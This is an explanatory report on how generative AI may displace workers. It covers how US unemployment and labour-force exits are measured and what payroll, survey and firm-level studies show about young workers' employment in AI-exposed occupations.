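# Job loss from generative AI and what happens to workers displaced in a downturn

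## How are job loss, unemployment and leaving the labour force measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. The most important kind for office work is the large language model, which can write, summarise, translate and program. Employers can use it to help their staff or to do work they used to pay staff for. The second use can displace some workers, meaning that they lose their jobs because the employer no longer needs their work, not through any fault or choice of their own.

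What happens to displaced workers depends a good deal on the labour market. A bookkeeper who loses a job may be back at work within weeks in a tight market, where there are few job seekers for each vacancy, but may search for a year or give up in a slack one, where there are many. Official statistics treat these outcomes very differently, and the unemployment rate can fall when people give up searching.

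### Employed, unemployed or neither

The US figures come from the Current Population Survey. Every month, Census Bureau staff contact about 60,000 households and ask what each person aged 16 or over did during a particular week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that they ask about work and job search, not whether someone is unemployed, and that a computer program then classifies each person as employed, unemployed or not in the labour force.

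Anyone who did any paid work that week is employed. A person without a job is unemployed if they could have started one that week and had actively looked within the previous four weeks, for instance by sending an application or contacting an employer. People on layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as unemployed even if they are not looking. The employed and unemployed together make up the labour force. Everyone else is outside it, including most retired people and full-time students, many carers, and people who would like a job but have stopped looking.

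The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. The participation rate is the share of the adult population, excluding people in institutions or the armed forces, that is in the labour force. The employment-population ratio is the share of that population that is employed.

A displaced worker who enrols in a training course and sends no applications counts as outside the labour force, because attending a course is not active job search. A shop assistant who loses her job on the Wednesday of the survey week still counts as employed, because she worked for part of that week. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect whether someone counts as unemployed. In the decade before 2015, only about a third of the unemployed were drawing regular benefits.

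The unemployment count also includes people who were not displaced and misses some who were. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026. Of these, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, including 1.7 million permanent job losers. Another 2.3 million were returning to the labour force, and the rest had quit or were looking for a first job. A displaced worker who finds a new job before the next survey interview is not counted as unemployed. A graduate who can't find work because firms now give junior tasks to software may well be counted without having lost a job.

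### The flows between the three states

The monthly change in unemployment is the difference between much larger flows into and out of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) tracks how people's status changed from September to October. Of the 7.1 million people unemployed in September, 1.87 million had a job in October (a monthly job-finding rate of about 26%), 1.56 million (22%) had left the labour force, and 3.68 million were still unemployed. Another 3.4 million people became unemployed, about half of them from jobs and half from outside the labour force, so unemployment fell by a net 41,000.

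For every six unemployed people who found work, about five left the labour force because they stopped looking or were no longer available for work. About 5.0 million people also moved directly from outside the labour force into a job, far more than moved from unemployment into one. Being outside the labour force is often temporary, so a one-month count of exits cannot show who has left permanently.

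The flows also distinguish two ways unemployment can rise. The separation rate, the share of workers who leave or lose their jobs in a given period, can go up, or the job-finding rate can fall while layoffs stay the same. The survey's three states do not capture every separation, because someone who moves directly from one employer to another is counted as employed in both months.

### How unemployment falls when nobody finds a job

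If 600 of 1,000 adults work and another 30 are looking for work, the labour force is 630, the unemployment rate is 30/630, or 4.8%, and the participation rate is 63.0%. If five of the 30 then stop looking, the labour force shrinks to 625 and the unemployment rate falls to 25/625, or 4.0%, even though nobody has found a job. The participation rate falls to 62.5%, while the employment-population ratio stays at 60%.

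The Bureau classes some of these five as marginally attached, meaning that they want a job, could take one and have looked within the past year, but not within the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are marginally attached workers who stopped looking for a reason to do with the job market, such as a belief that there is no work in their trade or that employers will think them too old. A translator who quits searching because she thinks AI has taken over translation would count as discouraged. If she had stopped because of childcare, she would be marginally attached but not discouraged.

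Alongside the official rate, known as U-3, the Bureau publishes wider measures that bring these people back in.

| Measure | Who is counted | As a share of | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 | The unemployed | Labour force | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | Labour force plus discouraged workers | 4.4% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus all other marginally attached workers | Labour force plus all marginally attached workers | 5.1% |
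| U-6 | U-5 plus people working part time who want full-time work | Labour force plus all marginally attached workers | 7.9% |

(There are two narrower measures as well, U-1 for people unemployed for 15 weeks or more and U-2 for job losers and people who finished temporary jobs.)

If all five people in the example are discouraged, U-4 is (25 + 5)/(625 + 5), which is 4.8% again. But once people have gone a year without looking for work, they drop out of U-4, U-5 and U-6 as well, even if they still want a job. In October 2026, about 6.0 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, but only 1.6 million of them were marginally attached. The other 4.4 million were in none of these measures. Participation and the employment-population ratio are therefore more reliable for tracking long-lasting exits, though both also change when the population ages or more people study.

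Something like the example happened in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000 while unemployment edged down from 4.1% to 4.0%, because the labour force had lost about 178,000 people. One economist quoted in the article called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that most people who want to work already do. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported economists' view that the economy may now need close to zero new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

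The fall of 178,000 in the labour force in October 2026 is well within the survey's sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the smallest statistically significant one-month change at about 673,000. Changes in the number of discouraged workers are even harder to detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) put the threshold for them at 150,000 in November 2025, and there were only 448,000 of them in October 2026. Their number would have to rise by about a third in a month for the increase to be statistically significant.

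### What automation does to the demand for labour

None of these statistics records why a job disappeared. To explain that, economists need an account of how a technology changes the demand for workers, and they usually start by dividing jobs into tasks. Most jobs involve several. A paralegal, for example, searches records, drafts documents, talks to clients and keeps the calendar, and a machine may take over one of these tasks but not the others.

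Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) built the standard task-based model in *Automation and New Tasks*, before generative AI was in wide use. They rank the tasks of production on a scale from N − 1 to N by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, labour's share of the value produced is N − I. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, workers receive 60% of the value.

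Automation raises I. If I rises to 9.5, labour's share falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Here, "displacement" means that workers lose tasks, and they may or may not lose their jobs. A productivity effect counters this. Production becomes cheaper, output grows, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. Total pay is the value of output times labour's share, so in this example output would have to grow by 20% to keep total pay unchanged. The third force, the reinstatement effect, is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises N. If N rises to 10.1, labour's share returns to 60%.

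In the model, the gains do not necessarily outweigh the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the worst technologies for workers are the "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service as it was in 2019. By the same reasoning, where labour is plentiful and wages are low, replacing a worker saves less, so the productivity effect is weaker and total demand for labour is more likely to fall.

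Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects of displacement and reinstatement on the demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.7% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35%. These figures should be treated with some caution because they were not based on a count of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, so anything else that lowered labour's share would look like automation. The model also predicts total pay, but not how a fall in it would divide between lower wages and fewer jobs.

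### Why the price of the product matters

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when a technology lowers costs. If it halves the cost of drafting a contract, people might buy a few more contracts or several times as many.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) explains how productivity affects employment in an industry. Employment equals the quantity sold divided by output per worker. If competition makes firms pass cost savings on to customers, a 1% rise in output per worker lowers the price by 1% and raises sales by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by roughly (ε − 1)%. For example, a 10% gain in productivity adds about 5% to the industry's jobs if the elasticity is 1.5, and removes about 5% if it is 0.5.

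Employment in the American textile industry first grew and later fell as technology improved. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and mill employment grew rapidly. Most people had owned very little cloth and bought much more as it became cheap, but eventually they had enough. Production jobs in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes this decline partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

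So theory cannot predict whether AI will add or remove jobs in, say, software or accounting without an estimate of how much more of these services people would buy at a lower price. Bessen's formula also applies only to technology that makes workers more productive, and he argues that full replacement of human labour has been rare. If AI came to do an entire job unaided, people in that occupation would get no extra work, even if demand were very elastic and sales rose.

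An outcome that is good for the economy as a whole may still be bad for displaced workers. Bessen (2019) concluded in *Automation and Jobs* that automation might force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries and learn new skills, even if it does not cause mass unemployment.

### Scoring jobs for exposure to AI

Researchers looking for AI's effects in employment data first need to know which jobs it could affect. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published the most common scores in 2023, using O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation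 with four equally important tasks scoring 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure of 0.625.

These scores measure feasibility. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a measure of actual use, which they call observed exposure. It uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests to Claude with O*NET tasks. A feasible task counts only if Claude receives enough work-related requests for it. It counts fully if Claude does the task on its own and half if Claude helps a person do it. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these values across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

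The two measures differ widely. On the 2023 scores, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33%. Authorising drug refills has the highest feasibility score, 1, yet Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude doing it. They say the reasons use can lag behind feasibility include legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero.

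The Eloundou scores reflect language models as they were in early 2023, and today's are far more capable, so a score of zero may be out of date. Doing a task twice as fast may also lead to half the staff or twice the output, and the score is the same either way. Observed exposure is more current but covers only Claude use, so it leaves out a firm that runs its call centre on another company's model. The data behind it have also changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who use both the Eloundou scores and the Economic Index to study payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, note that the Index's March 2025 release covered only the consumer application, while later releases include requests that businesses' own software sends to Claude. Differences between releases may therefore partly reflect changes in what Anthropic counted.

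The choice of measure can affect a study's results. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes in a review that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use, and that even the exposure measures give conflicting results. Office clerks may therefore be in the group most at risk under one measure but not under another.

Neither score is easy to assign to people looking for a first job. The Current Population Survey records the last occupation of unemployed people who have worked before, which lets researchers compare unemployment in exposed and unexposed jobs, but first-time jobseekers have no last occupation. As Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge, young people who cannot get into an exposed occupation may leave the labour force without ever counting as unemployed, and a comparison of unemployment rates by occupation would miss them.

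## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI?

Payroll records avoid part of this problem because they count people who have jobs and do not rely on anyone reporting that they are looking for work. The most detailed US study to use them is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has kept growing, though slightly more slowly than elsewhere. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen in the most exposed occupations and risen in less exposed ones. It is less clear whether AI is the reason, and economists who have looked at which employers use it have reached opposite conclusions.

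### What the payroll records show

ADP runs payrolls for US employers with more than 26 million workers in total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They include only full-time workers under 70, match job titles to standard occupations, and sort the occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by their Eloundou scores. Then they compare headcounts with those in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

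By June 2026, total employment in the sample had grown by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed quintile by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no evidence of widespread displacement in these figures.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19). Older workers show no comparable gap. At ages 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

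The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to their employment in other occupations, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. The measure also counts a shift between occupations twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Suppose that 57 of 100 young workers are in exposed occupations, as in the ADP sample in 2022, and that three of them are later replaced by three more workers in other occupations. Exposed employment has then fallen by 5% and other employment has grown by 7%, a shortfall of 11%, even though just as many young people have jobs. Young workers have still lost ground, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40.

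The shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm as a whole, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a single trend. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, reports that the adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. This weakens the study somewhat, because the adjustment was meant to check whether young people in exposed jobs simply happened to work for firms that were cutting back.

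Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little or none of it comes from more young people leaving. Pay has hardly diverged, although ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a good part of income in many exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI in an occupation matters. They used the Anthropic Economic Index to include automation, complementary use (Claude helping a person with a task) and total use in one regression. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on automation. The difference was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point from age 50. Occupations with more complementary use had slightly faster growth for workers over 40, with no detectable difference for the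 youngest.

They regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be reducing employment, and interest rates or remote work explain it less easily than they explain the overall gap. They interpret it to mean that generative AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than knowledge that comes with practice. But the occupations that score lowest on complementary use hardly appear in the Index, so the comparison is partly between occupations that use AI and occupations that don't. When they repeated the analysis with later releases of the Index, the automation result held up, but the pattern for complementary use was mixed.

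### How well the gap holds up

Other changes could also explain a fall in employment among young office workers. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and some economists think remote work has made firms less willing to take on beginners. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed quintile of occupations with the least exposed, holding other differences between occupations constant. The table gives the gap between the two quintiles in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. The researchers prefer the sample that goes back to 2018 because it also covers the period before the pandemic.

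| What they hold constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile still falls by 10% to 13% under five other measures of exposure.

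Controlling for education, however, cuts the gap by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other, where the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that these smaller estimates may understate AI's effect, because if generative AI is best at the codified knowledge that degrees teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect. But if something else has reduced graduate employment, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

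It is hard to separate the effect of AI from a general slump in graduate hiring, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed quintile. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall and exposure to AI made only a small difference, which suggests a broader problem with graduate jobs. But where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, which a slump in graduate hiring would not explain. This gap extends to workers as old as 30.

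The timing of the decline also fits poorly with AI as the cause. In the firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit office work less hard than other jobs. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by roughly another 17 points. The decline averaged about five points a year both before and after the release of ChatGPT, so it did not obviously speed up when generative AI arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level in late 2022, whereas the fall has continued for more than three years, including a period of falling interest rates. This is a good argument against a temporary cause but weaker evidence for AI in particular, and they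 also name disrupted schooling and remote work as possible lasting causes.

National survey data show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 percentage points at these ages between 2022 and 2024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations fell behind by 7 points in ADP's records but pulled ahead by 25 points in the survey.

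Some of this difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and manufacturing. But Tucker's analysis of government administrative data points in the same direction as the payroll study. The 19% therefore probably describes young people in private white-collar industries better than young people in general.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reached a similar result in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found some correlation between an occupation's exposure to AI and falling employment, but only for younger workers. They attribute the fall mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the labour force into a job, and much less to layoffs or to unemployed people struggling to find work. This would help explain why they see only a slight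 effect of AI on the unemployment rate so far. Their result shares the payroll study's main weakness, since it is also a correlation across occupations.

### Employers that use AI

All these comparisons sort workers by what AI could do in their occupation, or by how people in general use it there. ADP conceals its clients' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which firms have adopted AI. Their closest substitute is to compare states by how much people use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

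Other economists have tried to observe adoption directly. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in employment at firms that adopt AI with the change at other firms over the same period. The difference is a good estimate of the effect of adoption only if employment in both groups would have moved in parallel without it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, applied this method to LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, with data up to March 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose task is to build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these advertisements, they searched nearly 200 million for keywords and had a language model pick out the genuine cases. They identified 10,433 adopters, which make up less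 than 4% of the firms but 16% of the sample's employment.

Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. Then it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept rising on its earlier trend. Among adopters' junior jobs, those in highly exposed occupations shrank by about 7% relative to those in less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, although that result is only marginally significant.

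The decline came from reduced hiring. Firms that adopted AI hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a cut of about 80%. That figure is too high because they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much bigger and hire roughly 15, so the cut is closer to 25%.

The adopters' size is also the study's main weakness. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of the others. Firms like these may have had reasons unrelated to AI to cut junior hiring in 2023. The timing also leaves AI's role in doubt, because the decline began in early 2023, before the great majority of the adopters had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that these firms expected automation and stopped hiring early.

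Hosseini and Lichtinger find about the same 9% fall when they compare junior with senior staff in the same firm and allow for changes in each industry. Before 2022, the firms that later adopted AI did not cut junior employment more than other firms after unexpected rises in interest rates. When firms are lined up by the date of their first advertisement for an AI integrator, junior employment is flat beforehand and 8% lower two years later. This result makes a coincidence less likely, but it fits poorly with Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation for the early start of the fall, which is that firms cut back because they saw AI coming. In that case, some of the fall should appear before the advertisement.

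### The Danish null result

The best-known evidence against a fall in employment comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. The 2025 version ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which used records up to December 2024, ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

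Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots, which about 43% do, with workplaces that don't. They find no detectable difference in how total hours or the share of early-career workers have changed since ChatGPT's release. The data are compatible only with small differences, of at most 2% in total hours and a third of a percentage point in the early-career share. Workplaces that also bought their own chatbots and trained their staff show no difference either.

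Denmark has nevertheless seen a decline much like the American one. In the 11 occupations together, the share of early-career workers fell from roughly 8% in October 2022 by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024. Even if every workplace that encourages chatbots had suffered the largest loss compatible with the estimates, that would account for only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the decline. On these figures, employers' adoption of AI can explain at most about a quarter of it.

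Of the workers who use chatbots, 85% said they had put the time saved into other tasks, and many had taken on new ones, such as checking the chatbot's output. These new tasks fit the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, at least in the first two years.

Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a mild form of adoption, though, and the comparison group also used chatbots. At workplaces with no encouragement, no chatbot of their own and no training, 41% of workers had tried one at work. This makes any effect harder to detect. The estimates for single occupations are also imprecise, so the study could have missed job losses among, say, Danish customer support staff. And AI systems have improved greatly since December 2024, so the study cannot show how the agents of 2026 are affecting employment.

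The American and Danish results concern different groups of people, so they conflict less directly than they appear to. Hosseini and Lichtinger's "juniors" are everyone in an entry-level or junior position, about 41% of staff at the adopters, while the Danish early-career group is about 8% of workers in the 11 occupations. But the difference between the results is too large to be due to chance. A third of a percentage point is about 4% of the Danish group, so a 9% fall in early-career jobs at workplaces that encourage AI would have been visible.

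### Sweden, France and a Copilot experiment

Swedish researchers have found a decline about a quarter to a third as large as the American one. Lodefalk, Löthman, Koch and Engberg (2026, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger) used job advertisements and official registers to compare occupations within the same employer. Since ChatGPT's release, employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5.5% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly. Because the comparison is within the same employer, a firm's general troubles cannot explain the gap. But it could still be caused by something other than AI that has made work in exposed occupations less attractive to employers.

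Sweden's dismissal rules may also affect where the losses fall. Employers there must generally dismiss their most recent hires first, which limits their choice of whom to lay off, according to a ProMarket article on the Swedish findings. Nearly all of the adjustment in Sweden has come through hiring.

Aghion, Bunel and colleagues found that employment and sales rose at French firms after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. Even occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. But while employment grew where firms used AI for computer security, it shrank where they used it for administrative processes. The study covers AI adopted before generative AI was in general use. The adopters were also already larger and more productive than other firms, so they might have grown faster anyway.

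Evidence on generative AI in France so far comes mostly from surveys. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using it at the start of 2026, most of them lightly. The firms had seen some productivity gains and few other effects, but they expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review of international research by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, but notes an apparent slowdown in young workers' employment.

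Offering AI to workers at random avoids the problem that adopters choose themselves. Dillon and colleagues (2025) did this with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Humlum and Vestergaard report that take-up depended heavily on which firm people worked for, and that workers mainly used Copilot for tasks they could do without coordinating with anyone else. These findings concern how people work, not how many people firms employ. They do suggest that AI might save individuals time without changing headcounts partly because a firm usually has to reorganise a whole team's work before it can do without somebody.

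### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Difference-in-differences estimates measure only how AI adopters have fared relative to non-adopters, so they miss any effect common to both. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Suppose one accountancy firm builds AI into its work and another waits, but both stop hiring trainees because they expect software to do most of a trainee's job within a few years. Comparing the two firms would show no effect of adoption, because trainee numbers fell equally at both, while comparing trainee accountants with trainee electricians would show a large effect.

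Competition between firms can bias the result in the other direction. If adopters lower their prices and win customers from their rivals, they may hire while the rivals shrink. A study of adopters would then show job growth even if employment in the industry as a whole had fallen. This could partly explain the French results.

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think the problem is small in Denmark. The 11 occupations they study have kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked, and 99.5% of workers who do not use chatbots say that AI has had no effect on their earnings. They also argue that adopters can only affect other firms if their own employment or pay changes, and neither has. That argument works for competition, but not for firms that stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. They mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, alongside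 the state of the economy.

Comparisons by occupation would detect such freezes, but they also reflect every other difference between exposed occupations and the rest. Brookings lists over-hiring in the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among these differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can test some of them one at a time, as they did with remote work, but they cannot be sure they have thought of them all.

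The Danish and American studies of adopters also define adoption differently. The Danish study includes any employer that suggests that staff use ChatGPT, while the American study includes only those that advertise for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they miss "silent" use at firms that don't advertise for one. If silent use also reduces junior employment, then junior employment is falling in their comparison group too, and the true effect is larger than 9%. But firms that hire integrators may well be the ones that set out to cut staff, in which case the 9% estimate is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary employer buys a chatbot.

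Finally, the tasks within jobs are changing, and studies that use a fixed exposure score cannot account for this. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They found that the average advertised job became less exposed to AI from late 2023. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 39% from firms changing the tasks within jobs they still advertised (the rest came from the two combined). An occupation that drops its most exposed tasks keeps its old score, so if its headcount holds up, a payroll study will count it as an exposed occupation that AI has not affected.

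## Is AI the cause, and how much could the studies have missed?

Some studies find that young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but higher interest rates, the end of pandemic over-hiring or remote work may have caused the fall instead. Most of the studies that find no effect of AI are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

### Interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two Google economists, makes the fullest case against AI as the cause. It found, in a database of 238 million US job advertisements, that advertising in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March–April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March. By the summer of 2023 it had raised them by more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may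 have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance, and professional and technical services as unusually sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI, against less than 2% in the least exposed. They also doubt that firms could have replaced people with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline that the payroll study reported for young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not launch a business version of ChatGPT until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

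A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter while the other age groups stay the same size. Consistent with this, Iscenko and Curto Millet find that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

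This explains why the young lose most when hiring slows, but not why hiring slowed more in occupations exposed to AI. Interest rates would explain that only if those occupations were especially sensitive to them, and the evidence is against this. In a reply titled *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive than average, while construction, for example, is very sensitive and hardly exposed. The estimates cover broad groups of occupations and don't separate workers by age, so young office workers could still be an exception.

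The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with better data. It uses government records that link employers to their staff, and compares industries within states by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of industries, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Employment in this age group fell by 12.4% there over the next ten quarters, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker finds that exposed industries are not particularly sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline up to mid-2025 to such changes.

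That leaves at least three quarters unexplained, and AI may not be the cause. An immediate drop is also hard to attribute to AI, because firms could hardly have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Tucker also sees some evidence that trends in these industries had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and gives remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

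### Unemployment that rose before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims instead of job advertisements. US states report claimants' previous occupations each month, sorted into 22 broad groups. The researchers divided the number of claimants by employment to estimate the risk of being on unemployment benefits for each group in each state from January 2015 to October 2025.

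Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than construction workers, for example. That advantage shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. But the risk in the most exposed groups rose mainly before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. If AI had been displacing these workers, their risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates could account for the change. In a model that leaves rates out, exposure to AI appears to strongly raise unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. Once the model allows exposed occupations to react to interest rates differently from other occupations, that effect is no longer statistically significant. This shows how easily a study that uses November 2022 as its starting date can mistake something else for AI. The result is weaker evidence that interest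 rates were the cause. Rates rose steeply only once in the period, so anything else that hurt exposed occupations at the same time would look like an effect of rates.

Unemployment risk was at a low in early 2022, after the pandemic spike, and since ChatGPT's release it has been roughly what it was before the pandemic. Much of the apparent deterioration since early 2022 may therefore have been a return to normal from an unusually good labour market.

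Benefit claims also miss most people looking for their first job, which matters because the decline in the payroll study is in the hiring of young people. To include these people, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the market for graduates was weak overall, not only in work that AI can do. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that employers still valued those skills, although the effect is modest and students choose their own degrees.

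Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms might have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve. But in an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate without changing their hiring plans.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have conceded that factors other than AI probably explain at least some of the decline in young workers' employment before 2024. When they adjust for changes at each firm as a whole, the decline becomes statistically significant only in that year. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since something other than AI probably started the decline in 2022 and AI may have added to it from 2024, when the tools were better and more firms had them. But nobody has yet measured how much of the later decline is due to AI, and Frank and colleagues' graduate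 data stop in December 2024.

### Over-hiring, remote work and offshoring

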